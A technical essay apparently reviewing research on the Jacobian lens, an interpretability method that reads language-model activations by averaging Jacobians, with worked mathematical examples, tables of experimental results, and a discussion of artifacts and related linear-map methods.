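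Radhakrishnan and colleagues connected this matrix to what networks learn in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). If $W$ is a layer's weight matrix, $W^TW$ describes which directions in its input the layer amplifies. They found that, after training, $W^TW$ is nearly proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to the layer's input. The correlation between the two matrices was between 0.970 and 0.998 in networks that detected a necktie, a smile, rosy cheeks or a five o'clock shadow in pictures. This relationship is empirical, and *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) notes that its accuracy depends on the architecture, data and training procedure.

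The matrix also helps kernel machines, an older alternative to neural networks, learn which features matter. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes a method that alternates between fitting a kernel machine and computing the matrix from it. Squared gradients therefore contain useful information that a plain mean can lose. They can't replace the Jacobian lens, though, because they show which directions matter but not which words those directions make more likely.

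### A mean unlike its members

Take all the rotations of the plane between −90 and 90 degrees, in equal proportions. Each one preserves the length of every vector. In their mean, the sines cancel and the cosines average to $2/\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}d\theta = \frac{2}{\pi}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

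The mean of the rotations shrinks every vector to 0.64 of its length without turning it, although each individual rotation preserves length. If the rotations are spread evenly over the full circle, their mean is zero.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging matrices can also hide how much more strongly each one acts in some directions than in others. In a two-dimensional version of the paper's example, one matrix doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and another does the reverse. Each matrix scales one coordinate by four times as much as the other, but their mean multiplies both by 1.25.

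They found a similar mismatch in four open models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. For each model, they computed 768 Jacobians on texts that included code, poems, recipes, contracts and Wikipedia articles in six languages. They compared how strongly each Jacobian acts along its 100 strongest directions, and the mean Jacobian's pattern of strengths was unlike those of the individual Jacobians.

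This is less of a problem for the lens than it may seem, because applying the mean matrix to a fixed vector $v$ gives exactly the mean of the individual results, $E[J]\,v = E[Jv]$. In the rotation example, the vector (1, 0) lands at different points on the right half of a circle, and the average of those points is (0.64, 0). Before the final normalization, the lens therefore gives the average first-order effect of the activation across the corpus. But we can't determine from the mean how strongly the model responds in a typical context, or to which directions.

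### The mean Jacobian as a regression slope

Shi-Qi Yan and colleagues at Alibaba offer a statistical interpretation in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. Let $h$ be an activation in a middle layer, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Let $y$ be the average of the final-layer vectors at the same position and later ones. The linear regression that best predicts $y$ from $h$ has the slope

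$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\Sigma^{-1}.$$

If $y = f(h)$ and the activations $h$ are Gaussian, Stein's lemma implies that $W^*$ equals the mean Jacobian of $f$. SmoothGrad meets the Gaussian condition by adding Gaussian noise, but here the model's own activations would have to be Gaussian.

Yan and colleagues also derive the exact gap when they aren't. If $p(h)$ is the density of the activations, the gradient of $\log p(h)$ is $-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$ for a Gaussian. Let $r(h)$ be whatever has to be added to that expression for the actual distribution. Then

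$$W^* - E[J_f(h)] = E\big[(f(h) - E[f(h)])\,r(h)^T\big].$$

The gap is zero for Gaussian activations. It is also zero if $f$ is linear, because the Jacobian is then the same everywhere.

The gap can be very large for a saturating function. This table uses the sigmoid from the attention example with three sets of activations, all with mean 0 and standard deviation 6.

| Activations | Mean derivative | Regression slope |
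|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Half at −6 and half at 6 | 0.0025 | 0.083 |
| 99% at 0, the rest split between −60 and 60 | 0.25 | 0.008 |

The second row is the earlier example of points on the flat parts of the curve. The regression slope reflects the difference in output between the two groups, but the derivatives don't. In the last row, a few outliers determine the regression slope, while the ordinary activations determine the mean derivative.

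Ostrow and colleagues reject the Gaussian argument because transformer activations have heavy tails, with a few orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The closest case to this is the last row, where the regression slope is a thirtieth of the mean derivative.

Yan and colleagues accept that the match is inexact. In Qwen3-8B, they found that the non-Gaussian gap shrinks towards the output. So does the error from curvature, which no linear map can avoid. They use these two errors to explain why the lens's readouts are poor in early layers. But they add the squares of the two quantities to get a total, and the quantities have different units. One is an error in the output and the other is an error in a slope. If $D$ is the gap between the slopes, using the mean Jacobian in place of $W^*$, with the best constant term, gives a mean squared error of

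$$E\,\|y - W^*h - b^*\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(D\Sigma D^T),$$

where $b^*$ is the regression's constant. The second term weights the slope error in each direction by how much the activations vary there. With heavy-tailed activations this weighting could matter a lot, so the agreement they report between theory and measurement is hard to interpret.

### Why fitted lenses give different words

The tuned lens is also a fitted linear map plus a constant, but its readouts are rarely similar to the Jacobian lens's before the last few layers. We might expect them to be similar if the mean Jacobian were close to a regression slope. Gurnee and colleagues compared the directions that the lenses assign to the same token. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's directions were almost parallel to the logit lens's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The Jacobian lens's directions were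 nearly perpendicular to both.

In those layers, removing the tuned lens's constant made its readouts almost identical to the logit lens's. The tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output therefore came from the constant, which is the same for every activation.

This comparison is not a clean test of the regression theory, because the two lenses also have different targets. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's output, so it isn't surprising that it skips to the answer. The Jacobian lens is not trained to predict anything, and it also covers later positions.

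The *template lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues built to read words that span several tokens, provides a closer test. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The researchers averaged the activations at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average for all the words and multiplied the result by a slightly adjusted inverse covariance matrix. By Stein's lemma, this should give roughly the Jacobian lens's direction for the word if the activations are Gaussian and alone determine the output. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds exactly.

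On 50 two-step questions with single-token hidden words, the template lens was slightly better than the Jacobian lens at finding the hidden word and slightly worse at swapping it. But in early layers it sometimes gave the final answer instead of the hidden word, as the tuned lens does. Both the template lens and the tuned lens are fitted to the model's next output.

This target probably isn't the whole explanation, because the Jacobian lens gives similar results even when it includes only a position's effect on its own next-token prediction. So fitting a map to data seems to produce something that averaging derivatives doesn't.

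In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why regression and derivatives give different results. Regression takes contexts in which the model represents, say, basketball and finds what the final layer tends to contain, including related concepts that later layers add. A derivative measures the effect of strengthening the basketball signal very slightly in an arbitrary context. According to Nanda, such a small change doesn't trigger the further processing that a strong basketball signal would, so the lens shows what the activation already contains.

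The point about related concepts holds even in a linear model. Suppose the output is $y = h + 2c$, where $h$ is the activation we read and $c$ is a signal elsewhere in the prompt. Suppose also that both have variance 1 and that their correlation is 0.8. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $h$ is 1 in every context, but the slope from regressing $y$ on $h$ is $1 + 2\times 0.8 = 2.6$, because $h$ also helps predict $c$.

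The gap arises because the output depends on something besides $h$, while the regression theorem assumes that it depends on $h$ alone. Heavy tails aren't the cause, since the gap can occur when all the variables in this example are Gaussian. In a language model, the output also depends on the rest of the prompt. I think this dependence is a more serious objection to the regression theory than the shape of the distribution, because it would remain even if activations were Gaussian.

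The part about further processing is only partly right. A derivative includes the first-order response of every later layer, so a small increase in "spider" can still raise "8" in the question about legs. It doesn't include processing that begins only after a large change. In the second row of the sigmoid table, −6 and 6 could stand for a concept being absent and present. The regression slope there is 33 times the mean derivative, because only the regression includes the sigmoid's rise between −6 and 6.

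We could separate these explanations by fitting a regression to the same final-layer vectors that the Jacobian lens uses, at the same positions. If the regression's readouts still skipped to the answer, the difference in targets could not be the cause.

### A few pairs of positions

Both theories are about an average in which some Jacobians count far more than others. Yan and colleagues call a Jacobian's squared size its *energy*. A small share of position pairs holds most of the energy, and that share gets smaller towards the output.

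Energy overstates how much these pairs dominate the mean, because it squares the sizes. If one Jacobian in every ten is ten times as large as each of the other nine, the large ones account for 92% of the energy but only 53% of the total size. The mean also depends on direction, so many small Jacobians that point in similar directions can outweigh a few large ones that cancel each other out.

Yan and colleagues tested how leaving pairs out affects the lens. They built each lens for Qwen3-8B from the same 200 texts and tried it on six kinds of prompts with known hidden words. One score counts the layer and position combinations where a hidden word ranks in the top ten. The other counts the consecutive layers, counting back from the last, where the true next token ranks first.

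| Pairs in the average | Places showing a hidden word | Final layers showing the next token |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 0.94 |
| Top 50% by energy | 18.6 | 0.98 |
| Top 20% | 22.1 | 1.00 |
| Top 10% | 22.0 | 1.00 |
| Top 1% | 16.5 | 0.98 |
| Only each position with itself | 17.1 | 1.00 |
| Only different positions | 15.0 | 0.63 |

Keeping the top 10% or 20% raised the first score by about 18%. The gains came mainly on questions about translation, arithmetic and typing errors, while results on two-step questions got slightly worse. A higher score may also mean that the same word appears in more places, not that the lens finds more hidden words.

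The top 1% of pairs still gave 88% of the full lens's score. In the economists' model, where all the gradients share one direction, changing the weights in the average would not change its direction. Here it makes a modest difference, which suggests that the Jacobians have much in common but are not just scaled versions of the same matrix.

The pairs that link a position to itself account for much of the performance on their own. Yan and colleagues removed them to try to separate next-token prediction from the reading of hidden concepts. Both scores fell, so the two abilities don't come from separate sets of pairs.

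### Size, steadiness and consistency

Ostrow and colleagues split the lens's response to a direction into three factors. Let $K$ be the Jacobian from one position in a middle layer to a later position in the final layer, and let $v$ be a direction of length 1. For each context $c$, they average $K$ over later positions to get $G_c$, and then average $G_c$ over contexts to get the lens matrix $J$. They define

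$$a(v) = E\|Kv\|, \qquad \rho_\tau(v) = \frac{E_c\|G_cv\|}{E\|Kv\|}, \qquad \rho_c(v) = \frac{\|Jv\|}{E_c\|G_cv\|}.$$

The first factor, $a$, is the average size of the direction's effect. The second, $\rho_\tau$, is how steady the effect is from one later token to the next, and the third, $\rho_c$, is how consistent it is across contexts. The last two lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying all three gives

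$$\|Jv\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v),$$

because the denominators cancel. The table applies this formula to some invented directions.

| Effect of the direction | Size | Steadiness | Consistency | Lens response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Reverses at every other token | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady within a text, reversed in half of texts | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotates by up to 90° either way between texts | 10 | 1 | 0.64 | 6.4 |

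The strongest direction of the lens matrix is the one with the largest product of effect size and consistency, so a weak effect that never changes can rank above a strong one that reverses.

The formula is true for any set of matrices, so it doesn't show whether a real model has consistent directions. A direction could also rank first only because of its size. To check, Ostrow and colleagues built lenses for their four models from 512 Wikipedia articles. They measured the three factors for the 50 strongest directions on news, dialogues, poems, contract clauses and recipes.

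In all four models, the lens's directions were more consistent than random ones, and all three factors fell steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest. Directions from three standard methods, including principal component analysis, showed much less order. The result is informative because the researchers built the lens on some kinds of text and measured the factors on others, but it covers only one middle layer per model.

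They also average only over positions after the source, whereas the Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues includes the source position itself. Yan and colleagues found in their tests that the Jacobians at that position were among the most useful. The formula would still hold with those Jacobians included, but the measurements are of a slightly different lens.

Ostrow and colleagues controlled the factors by training small two-layer transformers to predict sequences generated from three hidden pointers on a ring of eight places. One pointer stayed still unless it randomly reset, and the others moved two or four places per token, so their effects on later tokens partly cancelled. The lens ranked the pointers in the predicted order in every training run at one layer and in all but one run at the other.

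Consistency across contexts was harder to predict. In another test, a separate signal indicated whether the displayed value of a pointer was true or reversed. The theory predicts zero consistency for a pointer that is reversed half the time, but the trained transformers showed much higher consistency. The network may undo the reversal early on and then handle both cases the same way. The consistency of a direction therefore depends partly on what the network learns, so we can't predict it from the task alone.

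### From directions to words

The strongest directions of the lens matrix are not the lens vectors for words. If $w_q$ is the unembedding vector for token $q$, its lens vector is

$$J^Tw_q = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i\cdot w_q)\,v_i,$$

where the matrix $J$ turns the input direction $v_i$ into the output direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. Each word's lens vector is a mixture of these input directions. A strong, consistent direction contributes little to a word if its output is nearly perpendicular to that word's unembedding vector. So the measurements on the top 50 directions don't show that the lens vector for "spider" has consistent effects.

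Which directions are strongest also depends on how we measure strength. *An Exploration of the J-Lens*, an unfinished blog post about Gemma-4-31B, found a few directions with enormous effects on the final-layer vector. But adding them to the model's activations changed its output very little, because the final normalization scales some directions down about 30 times more than others. Ostrow and colleagues also measure effects on the final-layer vector, but mention that other measures could be reasonable.

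None of the three factors includes how much activations vary along a direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can account for almost none or almost all of the variance in the activations. It is therefore unsurprising that lens vectors account for only a small share, but this doesn't follow from the theory.

### Errors that recur in every context

Averaging Jacobians keeps what they have in common, including any distortion they share. In August 2026, *R-Lens Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* tested the *R-lens*, which changes the derivatives before averaging them. The lens uses three rules from RelP, an alternative to attribution patching. It treats the divisor in each normalization step as a constant, replaces the slope of each neuron's activation function, and halves the derivatives where two signals are multiplied.

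The last two rules are path averages. Many models use the activation function $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The function's slope at $z = -2$ is −0.09, but the R-lens uses $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$, the average slope between 0 and −2. Halving both slopes of a product $x_1x_2$ is likewise the same as averaging them along a straight line from zero. The R-lens thus applies path averages inside each Jacobian and then averages the resulting Jacobians over a corpus.

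This made early layers much easier to read in most of the models tested. For the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens showed "basketball" at the token "Jordan" by layer 4, while the Jacobian lens did not show it until layer 20. The smallest models showed no gain, but the advantage grew with model size. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens's direction for the hidden word usually lowered accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's direction.

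The early layers therefore contain usable information about these words that the mean Jacobian misses. Averaging over more text would not recover it, because the individual derivatives also miss it across contexts.

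## Is the structure in the model or made by the averaging?

The directions that the Jacobian lens finds seem to belong mostly to the model, but the averaging determines which of them appear and how clearly. Edits along these directions change a model's answers in predictable ways, and vectors built without derivatives take effect at the same layers. But averaging can create patterns that aren't in the model, and researchers have only partly tested for them. Nobody seems to have published the simplest check for language models, which is to fit the lens to a network with random weights. The lens also depends heavily on how a model would respond to activations it never produces, and the training data don't fully determine those responses.

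### Five possible artifacts

An averaged result is an artifact if a network without the structure we infer would have given much the same result. Such artifacts have at least five possible sources.

| Possible source | Test | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator's preferences | Fit the lens to a network with random weights, or to one with known internal variables | Known variables: yes, in toy transformers. Random weights: apparently not |
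| The choice of corpus | Compare fits on separate halves of a corpus, or on different corpora | Halves: for an image encoder. Different corpora: for a language model |
| Word frequency | Remove the part of each word's score that ignores the activation, and count how many different words appear | Yes, on GPT-2 |
| A few extreme activations | Use medians, or leave out the extremes | Yes, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-2 |
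| Behaviour where no data lie | Average the on-data and off-data parts separately | Yes, on three open models |

Randomizing a network's weights showed that one saliency method's maps barely depended on what the network had learned. A language model with random weights could also give readouts that look sensible. Many models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn final vectors into logits. If the layers of such a model make only small random updates, the residual stream stays close to the original token vector and the mean Jacobian stays close to the identity, so the lens would mostly show the word at the current position. Prompts that test for a word absent from the text avoid this problem. The random-weight test matters more for claims about the lens's strongest directions, because their effects could be large and consistent even in an untrained network, where the skip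 connections are also the same in every context.

In toy transformers, we know what the network has to track, so we can see how the averaging affects what the lens finds. Ostrow and colleagues had trained such networks to follow three hidden pointers around a ring, and the lens ranked the pointers by how large and steady their effects were. They then changed the weights in the average. The ordinary lens weights all later positions equally, which emphasises effects that stay constant from token to token. Weights that alternate between 1 and −1 emphasise effects that reverse at every token, and intermediate patterns emphasise slower rotations. In one trained network, changing the pattern changed which pointer the lens responded to most. The network followed all three pointers throughout, so the structure was real, but the weights determined which part of it stood out.

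The choice of corpus seems to matter less. *JLD* (2026) uses a Jacobian lens on an image encoder to measure how different two pictures look. It compares the sets of directions that different fits select, scoring identical sets as 1. Fits on two separate halves of a 100-image corpus overlapped the full fit by 0.935 to 0.963, and a fit on ten images overlapped it by 0.877. The two half-corpus fits must overlap each other somewhat less, because each half is part of the full corpus. For language models, the best evidence is Wang and Reid's comparison of two corpora for Pythia, where the scores for finding hidden words hardly differed. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports that restricting the corpus gave no meaningful improvement. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of fits on two separate halves of a corpus for a language model.

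But agreement between fits only rules out sampling error, because a distortion that every text produces will appear in every fit. For example, Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the nearly empty readouts from early layers came from the model or the lens. The R-lens's success in those layers suggests that the emptiness is at least partly an artifact.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

In an independent test on GPT-2, a family of open models from 2019, the Jacobian lens did worse than the much simpler logit lens. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top choice for the next token across 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small version (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium version (355 million), and the two practically tied at the other layer. Fitting the Jacobian lens to 150 passages instead of 30 made no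 real difference. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, although its average includes effects on later positions.

The code was probably not at fault. Replacing the averaged matrix with the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, as it should, and the derivatives matched direct measurements of small changes.

Word frequency had a large effect on the scores. The model's final steps add to each token's score its own constant, which doesn't depend on the activation and correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Both lenses include this constant. When the researcher subtracted it, the median rank of the right token at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a random ordering would give a median rank of about 25,000, better than the Jacobian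 lens's corrected result. The Jacobian lens's apparent success at that layer came from the constant. The logit lens still did better than the Jacobian lens at every layer after the correction.

Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian lens's matrix made it score higher than the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers, but token frequency and extreme activations together produced that result. Reading the lens's top tokens was the only way to find this out. Across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever came first, and all of them were filler such as commas and spaces. A lens that always shows common tokens will score well on this test, because common tokens are often the right answer. The remaining entries belonged mainly to two coordinates of the residual stream where GPT-2 is known to have extreme values.

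In GPT-2, leaving the first 32 tokens of each passage out of the average improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, which is further evidence that a few unusual positions distort the mean. In Sonnet 4.5, neither this change nor using medians made much difference, though the targets in those tests were hidden words instead of the next token. How much extreme activations matter seems to depend on the model.

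I don't think GPT-2 is a fair test of whether the lens finds real structure. Ranking the next token is the wrong measure, because the Jacobian lens was also the worst of three lenses at this in Sonnet 4.5, even though it was the best at finding hidden words there. Predicting the next five tokens is closer to what the lens is for, but it still scores the words in the text rather than the steps the model takes to get there. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

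A test with hidden words would be fairer, but a model as small as GPT-2 medium may not work out many of them. Pythia-2.8B, eight times its size, failed most of Wang and Reid's two-step questions. The Jacobian lens still beat the logit lens on Pythia, so it can succeed on an old and fairly small model. The GPT-2 result is better evidence of how easily a ranking score can mislead than of how well the lens works in large models.

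### Directions on and off the data

A model's activations fill only a small part of the residual stream. We can picture that part as a curved surface. At any activation, some directions run along the surface, towards other activations the model could produce, and the others point away from it.

In the earlier example, $x_1 + 100(x_1 - x_2)$, the two inputs are always equal in the data. The part of the gradient along the data is (0.5, 0.5), which correctly gives a rise of 1 when both inputs rise by 1. The part perpendicular to the data is (100.5, −100.5). It makes up nearly all of the gradient but has no effect on the output for any input in the data.

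Mackey and colleagues split the Jacobian lens in the same way:

$$E[J] = E[JP_T] + E[JP_N].$$

At each activation, $P_T$ keeps only the part of a change that runs along the surface, and $P_N$ keeps the rest. The surface was estimated from how the activation would move if the last 16 tokens changed towards similar tokens. Each part was then used as a separate lens. For each lens, the table gives the share of hidden words ranked in the top ten, followed by the median rank.

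| Lens | Qwen-2.5 7B | OLMo-2 7B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Jacobian | 40% / 24 | 48% / 14 | 60% / 5 |
| On-data part | 27% / 84 | 19% / 125 | 37% / 34 |
| Off-data part | 35% / 46 | 47% / 13 | 57% / 6 |
| Logit lens | 37% / 39 | 50% / 10 | 55% / 6 |

The off-data part did nearly as well as the whole lens in OLMo and LLaMA, and in Qwen it did clearly better than the on-data part. The researchers had expected the on-data part to carry most of the signal.

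Some of this advantage may come from the split itself. The on-data directions made up about 3% to 17% of the dimensions, depending on the model and layer, so the off-data part keeps most of what the skip connections carry straight through to the output. That alone would make it resemble the logit lens, and the two have similar overall scores in all three models. But this can't be the whole explanation, because they do well on different prompts. On OLMo's typing errors, the off-data part had 77% of the hidden words in its top ten, compared with 30% for the logit lens. On arithmetic, the off-data part had 28% and the logit lens had 80%.

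The on-data part also cancels when averaged, especially in later layers. Mackey and colleagues measured this by dividing the squared size of the mean matrix by the mean squared size of the individual matrices, which gives 1 if the matrices are all the same and 0 if they cancel completely. Relative to the same ratio for the full Jacobian, the on-data ratio fell from 0.66 at layer 4 to 0.13 at layer 24 in LLaMA, and from 0.88 at layer 12 to 0.13 at layer 24 in Qwen. It fell less in OLMo, from 0.77 at layer 16 to 0.44 at layer 28. Most of the successful readouts came from layer 20 onwards, where the cancellation was strong in Qwen and LLaMA.

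This cancellation can occur even when the model responds consistently. Suppose the activations lie on a circle and the network copies its input, so every Jacobian is the identity matrix. The direction along the circle turns as we move around it, so the on-data parts of the Jacobians average to half the identity, which gives a ratio of 0.5. More generally, if the on-data directions make up a share $p$ of the dimensions and turn evenly through all of them, the ratio is $p$ even for a linear network. In LLaMA at layer 24, $p$ is about 0.08, so turning directions alone could account for the measured ratio of 0.13.

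In the circle example, the on-data mean still points the right way and is only weaker. A weaker mean needs more text to stand out from the sampling error. Mackey and colleagues doubled their corpus to 2,000 passages for this reason, and the on-data lens for Qwen was still improving noticeably as they added text. Part of the lens's poor performance may therefore be due to too little text.

Errors in estimating the surface could also hurt their method, because it treats any on-data direction that the estimate misses as off-data. The method recovered the right directions almost perfectly in a small network where they knew the answer. But they suspect it worked poorly on OLMo, where it disagreed almost completely with a second method.

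### What the off-data part depends on

Mackey and colleagues also split the activation instead of the Jacobian and read both pieces with the ordinary lens. In Qwen, the hidden word was in the top ten 55% of the time for the on-data piece, which was better than for the whole activation, and 1% of the time for the off-data piece. The figures were 57% and 21% in LLaMA, and 42% and 35% in OLMo. So in Qwen and LLaMA, the readable content of an activation lies mostly along the data, but the matrix used to read it comes mostly from off-data responses.

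These two results are compatible, because a direction can be on the data in one text and off it in another. Strengthening the "spider" signal a little in a text about spiders leads to another activation the model could produce, but in a contract about land it moves the activation away from anything the model would normally produce. Most texts in the corpus don't mention spiders, so most of what the lens registers about "spider" probably comes from places where the direction is off the data. This follows because Gurnee and colleagues set out to measure a concept's effect across contexts in general.

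The on-data part answers a different question. Mackey and colleagues work out what it measures in an idealized model, where each activation is a sum of a few perpendicular concept vectors. If the strength $a$ of a concept $c$ follows the positive half of a bell curve of width $\sigma$, the on-data average for that concept is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,E\big[a\,\big(f(h) - f(h - ac)\big)\big],$$

where the average covers activations $h$ that contain the concept. This is a weighted average of finite effects. It says how much the output would change if we removed the concept from the texts where it occurs.

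The lens relies on the network's responses away from the data, and Mackey and colleagues believe that training shapes these responses too. A network has limited capacity, and training tends to favour simple functions, so its behaviour away from the data isn't arbitrary. The results support this view, since an arbitrary matrix would not rank the right hidden words near the top. The spider example suggests a further reason to accept it. The data constrain the "spider" direction in texts about spiders, and the network uses the same weights everywhere else.

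The other interpretation is that the readout depends on something the data don't determine. In the toy function, we could replace 100 with any other number without changing the output on any real input. Models with nearly the same outputs can therefore give different readouts.

Both interpretations can be right. The first explains why the lens works on models trained in the usual way, and the second means that its success on those models doesn't guarantee it will work on the next one. Checking a model's outputs can't settle the question, so we need evidence from inside the model.

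### Evidence from outside the lens

Gurnee and colleagues got some of this evidence without Jacobians. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the lens showed the intermediate results 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. To check these locations, they averaged the activations over many problems where the first sum had some other value, subtracted the average over problems where it was 21, and added the difference to the residual stream at one layer. This changed the answer around layer 71 and had no effect much earlier or later. The same procedure worked for 42 around layer 79, and for 49 only in the last few layers. Each number took effect at the layer where the lens first showed it. This is good evidence that the lens identifies the right layers, though it comes from one problem and doesn't test whether the lens vectors point in the right direction.

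Swaps along the lens vectors test the directions, and they often change answers as predicted. The most convincing case uses the same arithmetic problem in Sonnet 4.5. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the most likely answer, and replacing 21 with 63 made it 133. In both cases, this is the answer the remaining steps give when applied to 63. If the "63" vector only pushed the model towards a particular output, both swaps should have had the same result.

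An intervention can still mislead by forcing a model into a state it never reaches by itself. Changing a model's training avoids this problem because the readouts then come from activations the model produces on its own. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Afterwards, words like "honest" and "integrity" appeared more often in its readouts, and it behaved more honestly even when nobody interrupted it. On a benchmark for fabrication, removing the lens vectors for 176 such words raised the trained model's dishonesty score from 0.07 to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. The averaging can't explain why removing the same vectors affected one version and not the other. On a second benchmark, removing 63 vectors also made the original model worse, so the effect was less specific to the trained model.

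In the middle layers, the lens vectors also match the input weights of the next MLP and the output weights of the previous one much more strongly than random directions do. The match with the next MLP is partly built in, because its input weights are among those used to compute the Jacobian. The match with the previous MLP is better evidence that the structure is in the model, because weights in earlier layers influence the Jacobian only through the activations.

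Independently trained models have similar patterns of similarity among their lens vectors, which an accident of averaging in one network wouldn't explain. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* compares 23 language models from five families. For each model, it computes the similarity between the lens vectors of every pair among 1,456 words, then measures how well these patterns agree between models. The words come from all levels of frequency, so common words alone can't produce the agreement. On a scale where unrelated patterns score 0 and matching ones score 1, models from different families scored 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words lowered the score to 0.002.

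Much of this agreement exists without the Jacobians. The unembedding vectors alone scored 0.64, and the mean Jacobians raised the score to 0.78. At the first layer they lowered it to 0.50, which fits the other evidence that the lens works badly in early layers. The researchers also built every language model's lens from Wikipedia text using the same method, so a bias in the text or the method could have made the lenses more alike.

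Shared text can't explain the results for image classifiers, because the classifiers were trained without any text and the researchers built their lenses from 1,000 photographs. The researchers found a rotation that matched a language model's lens vectors to a classifier's for nearly 600 class names, and applied it to 120 classes they had left out. A rotated word vector raised the score of the matching class above almost all the others. In the other direction, the classifier's vectors steered the language model's choice of words. A shared bias in the method would not by itself match the right word to the right class, so these vectors must reflect what the networks learned about the objects.

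These tests support the vectors for particular words but don't validate every readout. Gurnee and colleagues report that the top words at some positions make no sense to them. They don't know whether these words reflect noise from the averaging, a concept with no single-token name, or real content they don't recognise.

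## Linear maps that are exact for a single input

A corpus average describes what an activation tends to do across many texts. The opposite approach takes a single input and holds the nonlinear parts of the network constant at the values they had for that input. This gives a linear map that reproduces the network's output exactly for that input. But the map can badly mispredict how the output changes with the input, because the parts we held constant would change too.

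### A small network as one matrix

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and no *biases*, the constants that a layer often adds:

$$y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

At (3, 1), the neurons receive 4 and 2. Both numbers are positive, so both neurons are on and pass them through unchanged. We can therefore drop the ReLUs:

$$y = 2(x_1 + x_2) + 3(x_1 - x_2) = 5x_1 - x_2.$$

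The network has become a matrix with the single row (5, −1), which gives the correct output of 14. In general, if $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weight matrices of the two layers, the map is

$$A(x) = W_2\,D(x)\,W_1,$$

where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Deeper networks have one such $D$ per layer.

For this kind of network, $A(x)$ is also the ordinary Jacobian, because a tiny change in the input doesn't switch any neuron on or off unless that neuron's input is exactly zero. Multiplying the network's input by a positive number doesn't switch any neurons either, so the gradient is the same all the way from (0, 0) to (3, 1). Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would therefore give the same scores as the gradient at (3, 1) times the input, 15 and −1.

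If the network has biases, the map also needs a constant term. The saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has biases, and at $x = 2$ its slope is 0, so the constant accounts for the whole output.

### The same idea in a language model

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, extends this to transformers without biases, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. Each nonlinear step in these models can be written as $A(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. Golden runs the model on a prompt and then holds three things constant while computing derivatives:

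- the number that each normalization step divides by
- the gate in each activation function, such as $\sigma(z)$ in $z\,\sigma(z)$
- the attention weights

Golden calls the result the *detached Jacobian*, after the software command that makes a value constant in a derivative. It has one matrix $J_i^+$ for each token in the prompt, and the final vector is

$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the token's embedding. Each matrix depends on the whole prompt but multiplies only its own token's embedding.

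In 64-bit arithmetic, the sum matches the model's final vector with a relative error below one part in $10^{13}$, which comes from rounding. In an earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), the error was about one part in a million with 32-bit numbers and one in a thousand with 16-bit numbers.

This accuracy confirms the algebra, but it is weak evidence that the matrices explain anything, because many matrices give the same output for a single input. In the small network, the row (4.2, 1.4) also gives 14 at (3, 1), and we can get it by multiplying the input by 1.4, without looking at the weights.

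The scores also depend on what is held constant. If a network multiplies two signals, holding one constant gives all the credit to the other. Llama's MLPs contain such products, and Golden holds constant the signal that has passed through the activation function. *RelP* splits the credit equally between the two signals. Both choices reproduce the output exactly but give different scores, just as integrated gradients along different paths gave different scores with the same total.

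### How the map differs from the derivative

In a transformer, the detached Jacobian differs from the ordinary Jacobian because the gates vary smoothly with the input, and even a tiny change in the input alters them. The table again uses the activation function $z\,\sigma(z)$ at $z = -2$, where the slope is −0.09 and the fixed gate is 0.12.

| Change from z = −2 | True change | Ordinary slope predicts | Fixed gate predicts |
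|---|---|---|---|
| Raise to −1.9 | −0.009 | −0.009 | +0.012 |
| Set to 0 | +0.238 | −0.182 | +0.238 |
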